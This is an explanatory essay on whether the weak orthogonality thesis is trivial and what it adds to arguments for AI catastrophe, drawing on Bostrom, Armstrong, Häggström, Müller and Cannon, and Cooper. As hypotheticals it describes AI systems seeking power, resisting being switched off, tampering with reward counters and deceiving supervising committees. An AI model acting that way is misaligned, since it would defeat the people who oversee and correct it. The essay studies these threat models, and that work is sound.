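# Is the weak orthogonality thesis trivial, and what does it contribute to arguments for AI catastrophe?

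## The orthogonality thesis and its place in the argument for AI catastrophe

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" and wrote that agents at nearly every level of intelligence "could in principle" have "more or less any final goal". The name refers to a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point represents a possible agent.

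The thesis matters mainly to the debate about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. If it is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine far more intelligent than any person would also be wiser and kinder. It is natural to hope that such a machine would be, so anyone who fears catastrophe has to address that hope.

### Intelligence, final goals and "in principle"

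Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people might call a man unintelligent for devoting his life to a pointless project. Bostrom also avoids the word "rationality" on its own, because some philosophers hold that certain preferences are irrational however cleverly the agent acts on them. He takes no side in that dispute. An agent with irrational preferences could still be very good at getting what it wants, and that skill is what matters for predicting what the agent will do. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, thinks "efficiency" would be a better term and keeps "intelligence" only because it is well established.

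An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom (2003) described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips are its final goal, while steel and electricity are instrumental goals. In Bostrom's story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

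Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, responds to the objection that such an intelligent machine would see how silly its goal is. He answers that the thesis separates intelligence from goals and makes no claim about moral knowledge. A paperclip maximizer might write excellent ethics papers and go on making paperclips, because its one goal gives it no reason to act on what it has written. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes what would happen if the machine considered whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, because that is its only standard, and the old goal would nearly always come out ahead.

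The qualifier "in principle" limits the thesis to possibility. Each point on Bostrom's graph is a logically possible agent, and he says in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may not be easy in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. His remark that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like ones is a separate claim. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the thesis as the claim that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent with the intelligence and goal in question. Some designs may still be unable to hold some goals, and the thesis does not cover which designs engineers will want to build.

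The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent could not function, such as one that took it twenty years to look up. None of these exceptions rules out an intelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

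### The argument in numbered steps

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the case for AI catastrophe to two premises and a conclusion. They did so in order to criticise it, on the ground that the two premises rely on different notions of intelligence. But Häggström, who defends the argument against them, agrees that their version captures an important part of how many researchers think. An "existential risk" here is a risk of human extinction. With one intermediate step written out, the argument runs:

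1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it. (Müller and Cannon call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (**This is where the orthogonality thesis enters.**)
3. So a superintelligent AI might have a goal that is at odds with human existence. (From 2.)
4. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. (From 1 and 3.)

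Step 3 does not appear in the published version. Cannon added it in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, his post presenting the paper on the forum LessWrong ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). The step is useful because it states all that the rest of the argument needs from premise 2. Premise 1 may also be stronger than necessary. A commenter pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control. The reply was that the paper had meant "definitely", but that perhaps the argument does not require it.

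The argument needs a premise like premise 2, on which a superintelligence is not bound to be ethical, because premise 1 alone is compatible with a good outcome. Müller and Cannon note that the inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects superintelligent machines and is hopeful about what follows. Losing control to a machine that reliably did the right thing would not endanger humanity unless the right thing were to end humanity, and Müller and Cannon doubt that "risk" would be the right word in that case.

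A goal of making paperclips doesn't by itself conflict with human existence. Defenders of the argument usually derive the conflict from **instrumental convergence**, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. A paperclip maximizer makes fewer paperclips if someone switches it off and more if it controls more metal and energy, so people are in its way or have things it could use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines two separate claims, that certain means would be useful for a wide range of goals and that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. Money would be useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't address either claim,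 so anyone who accepts premise 2 can still dispute instrumental convergence.

More recent versions of the argument give the thesis a smaller role. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reconstructs one that starts from the claim that AI agents tend to seek power by default, and adds that developers could not be very confident, before deploying a new agent, that training had removed this tendency. The second step is supported partly by the orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney glosses as the point that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals, including an aversion to power. It is also supported by the claim that aligning an agent, meaning getting it to want what its makers intend, is hard.

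In Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad takes as the leading one, the thesis is not on the list at all. Carlsmith has six premises, about what will be true by 2070:

- It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
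- The problem will grow until humanity is wholly disempowered.
- That will be an existential catastrophe.

The third premise could hardly be true if powerful misaligned agents were impossible. So Carlsmith's argument depends on something like the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't have to argue for it separately, because it follows from a stronger claim that he has to defend anyway.

### How much of the thesis the argument needs

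Step 3 is much weaker than premise 2. Dung says that the risk argument assumes only that a superintelligence could have morally bad goals. Bostrom's thesis entails this and may be logically stronger. To show the difference in symbols, let P(*i*, *g*) mean that an agent with intelligence *i* and final goal *g* is possible.

- **Bostrom's thesis:** P(*i*, *g*) holds for nearly every *i* and nearly every *g*.
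- **What step 3 needs:** P(*i*, *g*) holds for some *i* far above the human level and at least one *g* that is dangerous to people.

The orthogonality thesis covers almost every combination of intelligence and goals, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires only one combination of high intelligence and a dangerous goal. An objection to the thesis may therefore leave the argument intact. Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis for the machines that people might build. "Incompleteness" is the view that there are large categories of goals no such superintelligence could have. "Convergence" is the view that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness contradicts the thesis, but it doesn't defeat the catastrophe argument if even one dangerous goal remains possible. Convergence defeats that argument only if the small set contains no dangerous goals.

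Häggström, who credits Armstrong with the idea, imagines a superintelligence that can revise its final goal, so that the goal moves through the space of possible goals, and asks where it could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If there is an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, it could settle in only one place. Häggström also allows for intermediate cases, with a moderate number of places to settle. The catastrophe argument still holds in any intermediate case where at least one of those places is hostile to human life.

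In another respect, the argument needs more than Bostrom's wording provides. A logically possible agent that nobody could build is no threat, so the "might" in step 3 has to mean that a real development effort could produce such a machine. Armstrong separates the claim that such an agent could exist in theory from the claim that people could build it, if they can build AI at all. He thinks his arguments make the second claim more likely but do not prove it. Dung finds some support for it in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. Engineers can train systems to excel at maximizing almost any reward, even a meaningless one, and some game-playing programs have collected points by moving in circles indefinitely. He says it is an open question whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward. But the argument only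 needs people to be able to build a superintelligence with one dangerous goal, which seems to me a much smaller assumption than that they could build one with nearly any goal.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry uses a thought experiment to distinguish two forms of the thesis. If aliens offered to pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. The weak form is that, since a mind can work on this goal, some possible agent pursues it without being paid. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that building it involves no difficulty beyond that of building intelligence and that of the goal itself.

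The strong form could be false while the weak one is true. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if a mental defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that defect would also make it a worse planner than a human paid to make paperclips. Then paperclip maximizers would be possible but handicapped. Yudkowsky means the strong form as a substantive claim that could turn out wrong. Neither form implies anything about how likely any goal is. Both also allow for good machines, and Yudkowsky first uses the thesis to support the claim that it is possible to build a nice AI. He then uses it to support the claim that people may fail in the attempt, and that the AI they end up with will not decide to be nice of its own accord.

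From here on, the **weak thesis** is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, including non-benevolent ones. It doesn't cover how likely any combination is. The **strong thesis** is Yudkowsky's further claim about difficulty.

Other authors use the labels "strong" and "weak" for different distinctions. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong thesis, that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in *every* environment, from a weak one, that each pairing is possible in *some* environment. Their counterexamples count only against the strong version. A paperclip maximizer surrounded by powerful rivals might rewrite its own goal so that its rivals could trust its promises, and under fierce enough competition it might abandon nearly all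 of its interest in paperclips. They accept the thesis in full where one AI is by far the most powerful agent, which is the situation most people have in mind when they imagine a superintelligence beyond human control. Armstrong uses "strong" for the claim that agents with more or less any goal can exist, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls weak. Armstrong's "weaker" thesis is that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals.

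Critics say the weak thesis is trivially true and therefore adds nothing to the case that advanced AI threatens humanity. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls it a "trivially defensible position". Defenders such as Armstrong reply that the thesis shows that we cannot assume a machine will be moral just because it is highly intelligent.

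## What it means to call a premise trivial

Someone who calls the weak thesis trivial could mean any of four things:

- It is true by definition, so anyone who understands the words can see that it is true.
- It is obvious on reflection. The words alone don't settle it, but a little thought does.
- Nobody disputes it.
- It is idle, meaning that taking it out of the argument would change neither the argument's validity nor the support for its conclusion.

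Of the four descriptions, only "idle" implies that the thesis contributes nothing to the case for AI catastrophe. The other three describe how secure a premise is, and security is normally a strength.

### A trivial premise that an argument needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* discusses the argument that Peter is Greg's cousin because he is Greg's mother's brother's son. The argument has a second premise when written out in full.

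1. Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son.
2. A person's mother's brother's son is that person's cousin.
3. So Peter is Greg's cousin.

Premise 2 is true by definition, obvious, and undisputed. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow from premise 1 by logical form alone, because the word "cousin" doesn't occur in premise 1. Many philosophers therefore deny that the short version is deductively valid. But anyone who understands the family words can safely reason straight from 1 to 3. The encyclopedia calls this a material consequence, which depends on what the sentences mean as well as on their form.

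There are at least three ways to test whether a premise contributes anything to an argument. One is to delete it and check whether the conclusion still follows. By this test, premise 2 contributes something only if the argument has to be formally valid, because the conclusion follows without it if people may rely on the meanings of the words.

Another test is whether learning the premise T changes the probability of the conclusion C, that is, whether P(C | T) differs from P(C). For someone who is already certain of T, the two are always equal, so a premise that everyone knows will look useless even if the conclusion would lose its support without it. The test is informative only for someone who hasn't yet taken the premise into account. Greg learns nothing from premise 2, but a student of English who knows how the two men are related and has never seen the word "cousin" goes from guessing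 at the conclusion to being certain of it.

We can also ask whether the premise answers an objection someone holds. Suppose Greg invites all his cousins to his wedding, and an uncle complains about Peter's invitation because he thinks only the children of a father's siblings are cousins. Premise 2 answers the uncle, but guests who never shared his doubt don't need it.

Without the orthogonality thesis, the two-premise argument for AI catastrophe has only the premise about losing control, and the conclusion doesn't formally follow from that premise alone. Tarsney likewise counts the thesis as one of two "significant" further premises between power-seeking and catastrophe. As for objections, Armstrong wrote in a 2012 draft that his paper would succeed if it forced people who expect a smart AI to find the right morality to argue for that view instead of assuming it. The LessWrong post *contra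 nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, by the user tailcalled, presents the thesis as the answer to an argument that Yudkowsky himself once made. Critics' strongest case is on the probability test, because the thesis is compatible with any probability that an AI will have bad goals.

A critic could also use the family argument to press the charge of triviality. If the thesis were part of the meaning of "intelligence", anyone who understood the claim that superintelligent AI is coming could leave the thesis out, as Greg leaves out the definition of "cousin". So it matters whether the thesis is true by definition.

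### Two meanings of "intelligence"

If intelligence is instrumental rationality, the thesis is close to trivial. Bostrom's example of an agent with irrational preferences comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares in the normal way about his future pains and pleasures unless they fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, but he could plan flawlessly around that preference and so count as highly intelligent in this sense.

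Still, two things can be defined separately and be impossible to separate. "Equilateral" means having equal sides and "equiangular" means having equal angles, but in ordinary flat geometry, any triangle that is one is also the other. A commenter on Armstrong's draft described how intelligence and goals might be linked similarly. Perhaps a machine needs philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and perhaps that ability leads every machine that has it to one particular goal. "Intelligence" would still mean skill at choosing means, but every machine that improved itself past that point would have the same goal. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show this was very unlikely, not impossible, but he can't show even that from the definition of intelligence alone.

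The thesis is much easier to dispute if intelligence includes reflecting on which goals are worth having, or has values built into it in some other way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic for assuming an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Its argument is mainly about how evolved minds become intelligent, and doesn't settle whether the same holds for machines that people train for other purposes. An intelligence full of values of this kind could also be very dangerous, since needing to survive and flourish doesn't make an organism benevolent.

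### Does the catastrophe argument change the meaning halfway?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: the ability to perform most or all cognitive tasks that humans can, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. Müller and Cannon challenge the argument's validity on similar grounds.

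Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but under different meanings of "intelligence." The claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control is plausible if "intelligence" means *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without ever questioning it. But an argument is invalid if its main term changes meaning between premises, so they test the argument using each meaning in both premises.

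Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to reject that goal. A machine that greatly exceeds humans in every domain should be able to do the same, and Müller and Cannon say the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to become credible for such a machine.

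Suppose instead that the argument is about instrumental intelligence throughout. AI systems already play Go far better than people, and they threaten nobody, because their calculations cover only the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagines a chess computer that becomes dangerous once it takes into account that electricity, computing power and its own survival affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon see this ability to step outside the task as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that can rethink its problem as the general does should also be able to rethink its goals.

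Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear catastrophe suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they apparently also suppose it could not have the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. The two find this distinction arbitrary.

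Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal or other, and on his view the general's wider perspective is just a better way of finding means. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which reflection might fail to change a superintelligence's behavior, and he goes through them:

- The machine is unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can do any thinking that humans can.
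- It is able to reflect on them but doesn't. He thinks this is an open question, and that the answer may depend on the design.
- It reflects but doesn't revise them. This is his main answer: like the paperclip maximizer considering ecosystems, the machine would judge a new goal by its old one.
- It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve.

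Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a paperclip maximizer that rewrites its goal under pressure from powerful rivals. But it would do so because the change led to more paperclips, so it would still be reasoning instrumentally when it gave up its goal.

He replies to the AlphaGo+++ example that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine can mean either that the machine can consider it or that the machine would conclude it is true. The machine can certainly consider whether killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, but it wouldn't necessarily conclude that it is. Intelligence doesn't help anyone reach a false conclusion. The more intelligent a machine is, the less likely it is to decide that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", which is the only standard this machine has, then killing all humans is not bad when the number of wins stays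 the same.

This reply assumes that no other meaning of "bad" would motivate every intelligent agent. Häggström admits that the reply fails if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. The Tall Order holds that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. The last claim is a strong form of **moral internalism**, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Häggström is skeptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability. He also concedes that his defense of stable goals is slightly circular, since it assumes that an agent could have a stable goal of making paperclips.

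Häggström has the stronger case on validity, because he offers one meaning of "intelligence" on which both premises are at least defensible. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but they would need to show that every such machine would end up with harmless goals. Human beings are a poor precedent for that. Armstrong's list of intelligent people with terrible ethics includes Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran the Japanese army's biological experiments on prisoners. Both had general intelligence in the ordinary human sense and were able to reflect on their goals.

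But under Häggström's defense, the thesis is no longer true by definition. A notion of intelligence broad enough to support the claim about losing control has to include thinking about ethics, and the thesis then depends on the Tall Order being false, which is a disputed philosophical position. Müller and Cannon make a related point about two ways of repairing the argument. A defender could add that no goal is better than any other, or that an AI might see what is right and have no motivation to do it. Either addition would need its own defense, and they think the one about motivation would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

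### Are the definitions any good?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose calls the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused", as *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* reports. Belrose objects that the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that would make the thesis trivially true are bad and unhelpful. Belrose thinks the thesis is false, and that it would be trivial even if it were true.

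For the word "intelligence", a reasonable answer is that a machine that skilfully pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whatever we call its skill. Armstrong makes the same point by changing the vocabulary. He says it sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task.

The complaint about "goal" is harder to answer. Armstrong says the thesis would be "trivially true" for a machine whose programmers give it a utility function, which is a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The programmers could change such a machine's goal just by replacing the function. But he adds that many designs, including neural networks, don't work like this, and neither do humans. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can directly replace the goal of one with another.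 Defining a goal as a utility function therefore doesn't make the thesis trivial for the systems that leading developers are building, and the thesis still needs an argument in their case.

### Possible in logic, in nature and in practice

A claim can be obvious without being true by definition. How obvious the weak thesis is depends on what kind of possibility it asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples of the different meanings of "cannot". Nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature rules it out. In practice, nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast, but neither logic nor physics rules it out.

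An intelligent paperclip maximizer is *logically* possible if its description is consistent with the laws of logic, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term. It is *physically* possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature, and *practically buildable* if people could make one by methods within their reach. Anything people can build is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. So the claim that such a maximizer is possible becomes stronger, and easier to doubt, as the sense of "possible" becomes more practical. Armstrong goes through the same progression in his 2013 paper and becomes less confident as he goes.

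Armstrong begins with purely theoretical agents. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that collects as much reward as possible in whatever environment it meets. No computer could run it, but if AIXI were rewarded for progress towards some measurable goal, it would pursue that goal with supreme capability. In a 2012 draft, Armstrong wrote that at this level the thesis "seems trivially true". A commenter objected that AIXI can maximize only the signal it receives. An agent that wants a high reading on a paperclip counter is different from one that wants paperclips, because it could get what it wants by tampering with the counter. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction. In the published version, he limits the claim to measurable goals even in this easiest case, sets problems of measurement aside in a footnote, and says only that the thesis "seems true".

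Next come agents that could exist in our universe, whether or not anyone could build them. Armstrong imagines that an AIXI-like agent has to design a machine that runs on realistic resources and pursues the designer's goal. The designer itself is impossible, but he argues that this doesn't matter, because if it would succeed then a suitable design exists. Anyone who disagrees has to say that for some goal G:

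- no efficient real-world algorithm could have G;
- a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to produce one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years to try;
- a rich human or alien society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so;
- no pattern of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could produce a highly efficient agent with G.

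Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, and says the one about human society runs against everything we know about human nature. But he also says the rest follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so the list shouldn't count as several independent arguments. The thought experiment also has a gap, because the designer would find the best machine for G that physics allows, and for some goals that machine might not be very intelligent. This isn't a serious worry for paperclips, which people already know how to make in large numbers, but the general claim needs more support than the thought experiment provides.

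Armstrong then considers what people could build, starting with human-level AI. Apart from the machines with a replaceable utility function, his main evidence is the variety of human goals. He thinks that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they could build one with any goal that some human has ever had, most directly by copying that person's brain in software. To go beyond human goals, he suggests combining a program that values its own survival with another that checks whether the first is serving G and punishes or erases it if not. He also considers a "more speculative" option, editing the mind of a dedicated charity worker so that it values paperclips instead of saved lives. These are reasonable guesses about engineering, and a reader could doubt any of them without contradiction.

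Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable for superhuman AI. People would have to reach superintelligence by some process, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, and that process might be unable to produce certain goals. He answers that designers would do everything they could to preserve the goals they wanted. He also suggests connecting a human-level AI with goal G to an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. The AI would ask the oracle about the results of each possible action and choose the one that served G best. A committee of human-level AIs could also supervise a superintelligence on behalf of G, though he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence can deceive any committee. His remaining suggestions are tricks that he says "may or may not work". The oracle is his best argument, but someone who thinks that great intelligence brings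 its own goals is likely to doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence that simply answers anyone's questions.

By this stage the thesis is plausible but no longer obvious. The brain-copying argument matters most because the catastrophe argument needs only one dangerous goal. Some humans have had very dangerous goals, so if people could copy a human mind, they could build a human-level AI with such a goal. It remains uncertain whether the AI would keep that goal if it became superhumanly intelligent.

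### No known law and no law

Sasha Cooper, in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, points out that the possibility claim is ambiguous. It could mean that we *know of* no mathematical proof or physical law that ties intelligence closely to motivation, which Cooper thinks is too trivial to need any argument. Or it could mean that there *is* no such law, which Cooper regards as an open question. The formula relating mass to gravitational force would have seemed wildly improbable long before its discovery, and a law relating intelligence to goals might seem equally improbable now.

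Philosophers describe the "no known law" reading as a claim about epistemic possibility, or what the available evidence doesn't rule out. A detective who says that Fred can't be the killer means that the evidence rules him out, and another detective with less evidence might truthfully say that he could be. Something can be epistemically possible but in fact impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of gold, which has atomic number 79. Before the chemistry was done, nobody could rule out that the number was 78. But on the view that gold's atomic number is essential to it, no substance with atomic number 78 could have been gold.

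Armstrong's draft included a separate version of the thesis that began "As far as we know now". He expected this version to become less useful as researchers learned how AI would really work and narrowed the range of likely goals to the ones designers wanted and the particular mistakes they tended to make. On the eve of the first AIs, he wrote, it would probably have "pretty much collapsed", even though people could still in theory build an AI with any goal. The published paper leaves this section out.

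Step 3 of the catastrophe argument is that a superintelligent AI might have a goal at odds with human existence, and "might" is ambiguous here in the same way. It could mean that nobody can yet rule out such an AI. Step 3 is then trivially true, though it would become false if someone discovered a law that makes every superintelligence benevolent. "Might" could also mean that people really could build such an AI, which makes step 3 a claim about the world. If such a law exists, that claim is already false, even if nobody has discovered the law.

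## The charge that a bare possibility says nothing about likelihood

Suppose people really could build a superintelligence with a dangerous goal. Critics of the catastrophe argument reply that this leaves open how likely they are to do it. Written out in full, the charge is:

1. The weak thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.
2. Something possible can have almost any probability.
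3. So the weak thesis can be true if the chance that a superintelligence will have harmful goals is one in a billion, and it can be true if the chance is 99 percent.
4. A claim that fits every level of risk gives no reason to believe in one level over another.
5. How much people should worry about AI depends on the level of risk.
6. So the weak thesis gives no reason to worry about AI.

Defenders accept steps 1 to 3, since the thesis as stated on Arbital is explicitly about which agents can exist. Step 4 looks right except when applied to people who had ruled out harmful goals because they thought great intelligence excludes them. The weak thesis contradicts that view, so it should matter to them.

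A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* illustrates the charge with a comparison that he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Engineers could in principle give a car any goal, but this has next to no bearing on the goals that cars will have in the real world. People judge the danger of self-driving cars by what the makers want, how well their methods work and how often the cars crash, not by whether a murderous car is possible. The comparison doesn't show that AI is as safe as cars, because no one has an accident record for superintelligence. A defender could say that the missing record is itself worrying, but that is a different argument from the one based on bare possibility.

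The weak thesis is true in two futures at opposite ends of the range. Cooper describes one in which giving an AI goals that suit humans is about as easy as giving it any others. Nearly all developers want their systems to have such goals, so nearly all the systems would have them. In the other, an AI's goal might be like a random draw from an enormous set of possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human life.

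The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) made an early version of the charge in *Superintelligence*, a review with the same main title as Bostrom's book. Goertzel thinks Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments have some logical foundation. But he complains that, in informal discussion, people treat formal arguments about how bad the worst case would be as if they showed that it was likely. He also thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of one kind of design, a machine that maximizes reward, as dangers of AI in general. The two complaints are related, because the fact that some possible machines would be dangerous doesn't show that the machines people build will be.

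### Three claims under one name

Cooper's post, from 2022, sets out the charge at greater length. It distinguishes three claims that people make in the name of orthogonality:

- *Possibility:* almost any set of motivations could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly to humans.
- *Substantial risk:* there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, and caution is wise until we can be very confident that it won't be.
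- *Independence:* intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so AI is extremely unlikely to have goals that suit humans.

Cooper accuses advocates of AI safety in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, of sliding between these claims. This move is called a "motte and bailey", after a type of medieval castle whose occupants retreated from a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey) to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. An advocate talks as if AI will probably be hostile, retreats to "I only said it was possible" when someone objects, and goes back to talking about probable hostility once the objector has left. Cooper worries that this has led people to overestimate the chance of hostile AI, and so to give AI work too high a priority over other causes.

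The distinction is useful, but the second and third claims each need more care than the post gives them. In the summary at the top, Cooper defines the second claim as a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, but later describes it as the claim that we should not expect a strong relationship in practice between intelligence and final goals. Either could be true without the other. Intelligence might have little to do with goals while developers reliably give their systems good ones, or it might be strongly related to goals that are bad for us.

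Independence has a similar problem. In the language of probability, it means that learning how intelligent an agent is doesn't change the probability that it has a given goal:

P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal)

Suppose developers succeed in giving harmless goals to 99 out of every 100 systems, whether simple or superintelligent. Then independence holds, and the chance that a given superintelligence has harmful goals is 1 percent. To conclude that AI is almost certain to be hostile, we also have to assume that an AI's goal is like a random sample from all possible goals. Cooper mentions this assumption but includes it under independence, even though a person could accept independence without it.

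Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes roughly this point in a comment on the post. He accepts something like the claim that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. He thinks it much less likely that an AI made by human programmers will have a uniformly random goal, although he is pessimistic about how AI will turn out. "Human programmers are not uniformly-randomly sampling the space," he writes, adding that he hopes this is so. Cooper replied that it is hard to make sense of a statistical relationship across a space of possible algorithms without imagining the space full of actual ones. That is a fair objection to the word "statistical", since any frequency in such a space depends on how we count. But it doesn't undermine Byrnes's main point, because how we count possible algorithms doesn't affect which ones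 programmers will write.

### Do people confuse them?

Cooper blames the confusion partly on the language of the two founding papers, but doesn't think either was meant to mislead. One problem is the word "orthogonal", which means "not correlated" in the most popular comments on two question-and-answer threads about statistics. That meaning would turn the thesis into the independence claim. Another problem is Armstrong's statement that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on goals. Armstrong probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but Cooper thinks the more natural reading is that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any goal. Byrnes replied that anyone who reads it that way misunderstands the word "constraint".

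Cooper has a better example in Armstrong's conclusion that we cannot rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent. People rely on things that aren't perfectly certain, such as the sun rising, so saying that we can't rely on something suggests a real chance that it will fail. But Armstrong's paper contains no argument about chances. The conclusion can also be read innocently, to mean that intelligence alone is not good enough evidence of morality, whatever the chances turn out to be.

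The post's evidence about what people believe is thin. Cooper decided to write it after several conversations in which effective altruists answered doubts about the level of AI risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about orthogonal axes. Cooper then ran two polls. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that an agent's intelligence has "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" to what it wants, but one reader noted that they might have meant only that neither strictly implies the other. In the second poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. But someone commented early in that poll that the "no statistical relationship" answer was clearly false, which presumably put others off choosing it.

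Cooper says that the samples were very small, and guesses that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis understand it as independence. This range is close to the results of the two polls taken at face value. In the first, 14 of 16 people (88 percent) seemed to hold the independence reading, and in the second, up to 3 of 13 (23 percent) held it. So the polls show little except that the answer depends heavily on how someone asks the question.

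A later edit adds three examples from well-known sources. As Cooper quotes them:

- A paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues on the cost-effectiveness of preparing for global catastrophes describes an AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom for it.
- The philosopher William MacAskill, in his book *What We Owe the Future*, describes a scenario that he associates with *Superintelligence*, in which one AI redesigns itself until it is far more capable than humanity. He writes that "almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims".
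- Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, asks in a comment why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think we would.

The first is the clearest case, because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals are possible and does not imply that the actual ones will be arbitrary. MacAskill is describing a scenario, and an AI's aims could differ from humanity's without being dangerous. Miles does argue about likelihood, but his argument depends on treating the development of AI as something like a shot in the dark. That is a large assumption, but at least he states it openly, so others can dispute it.

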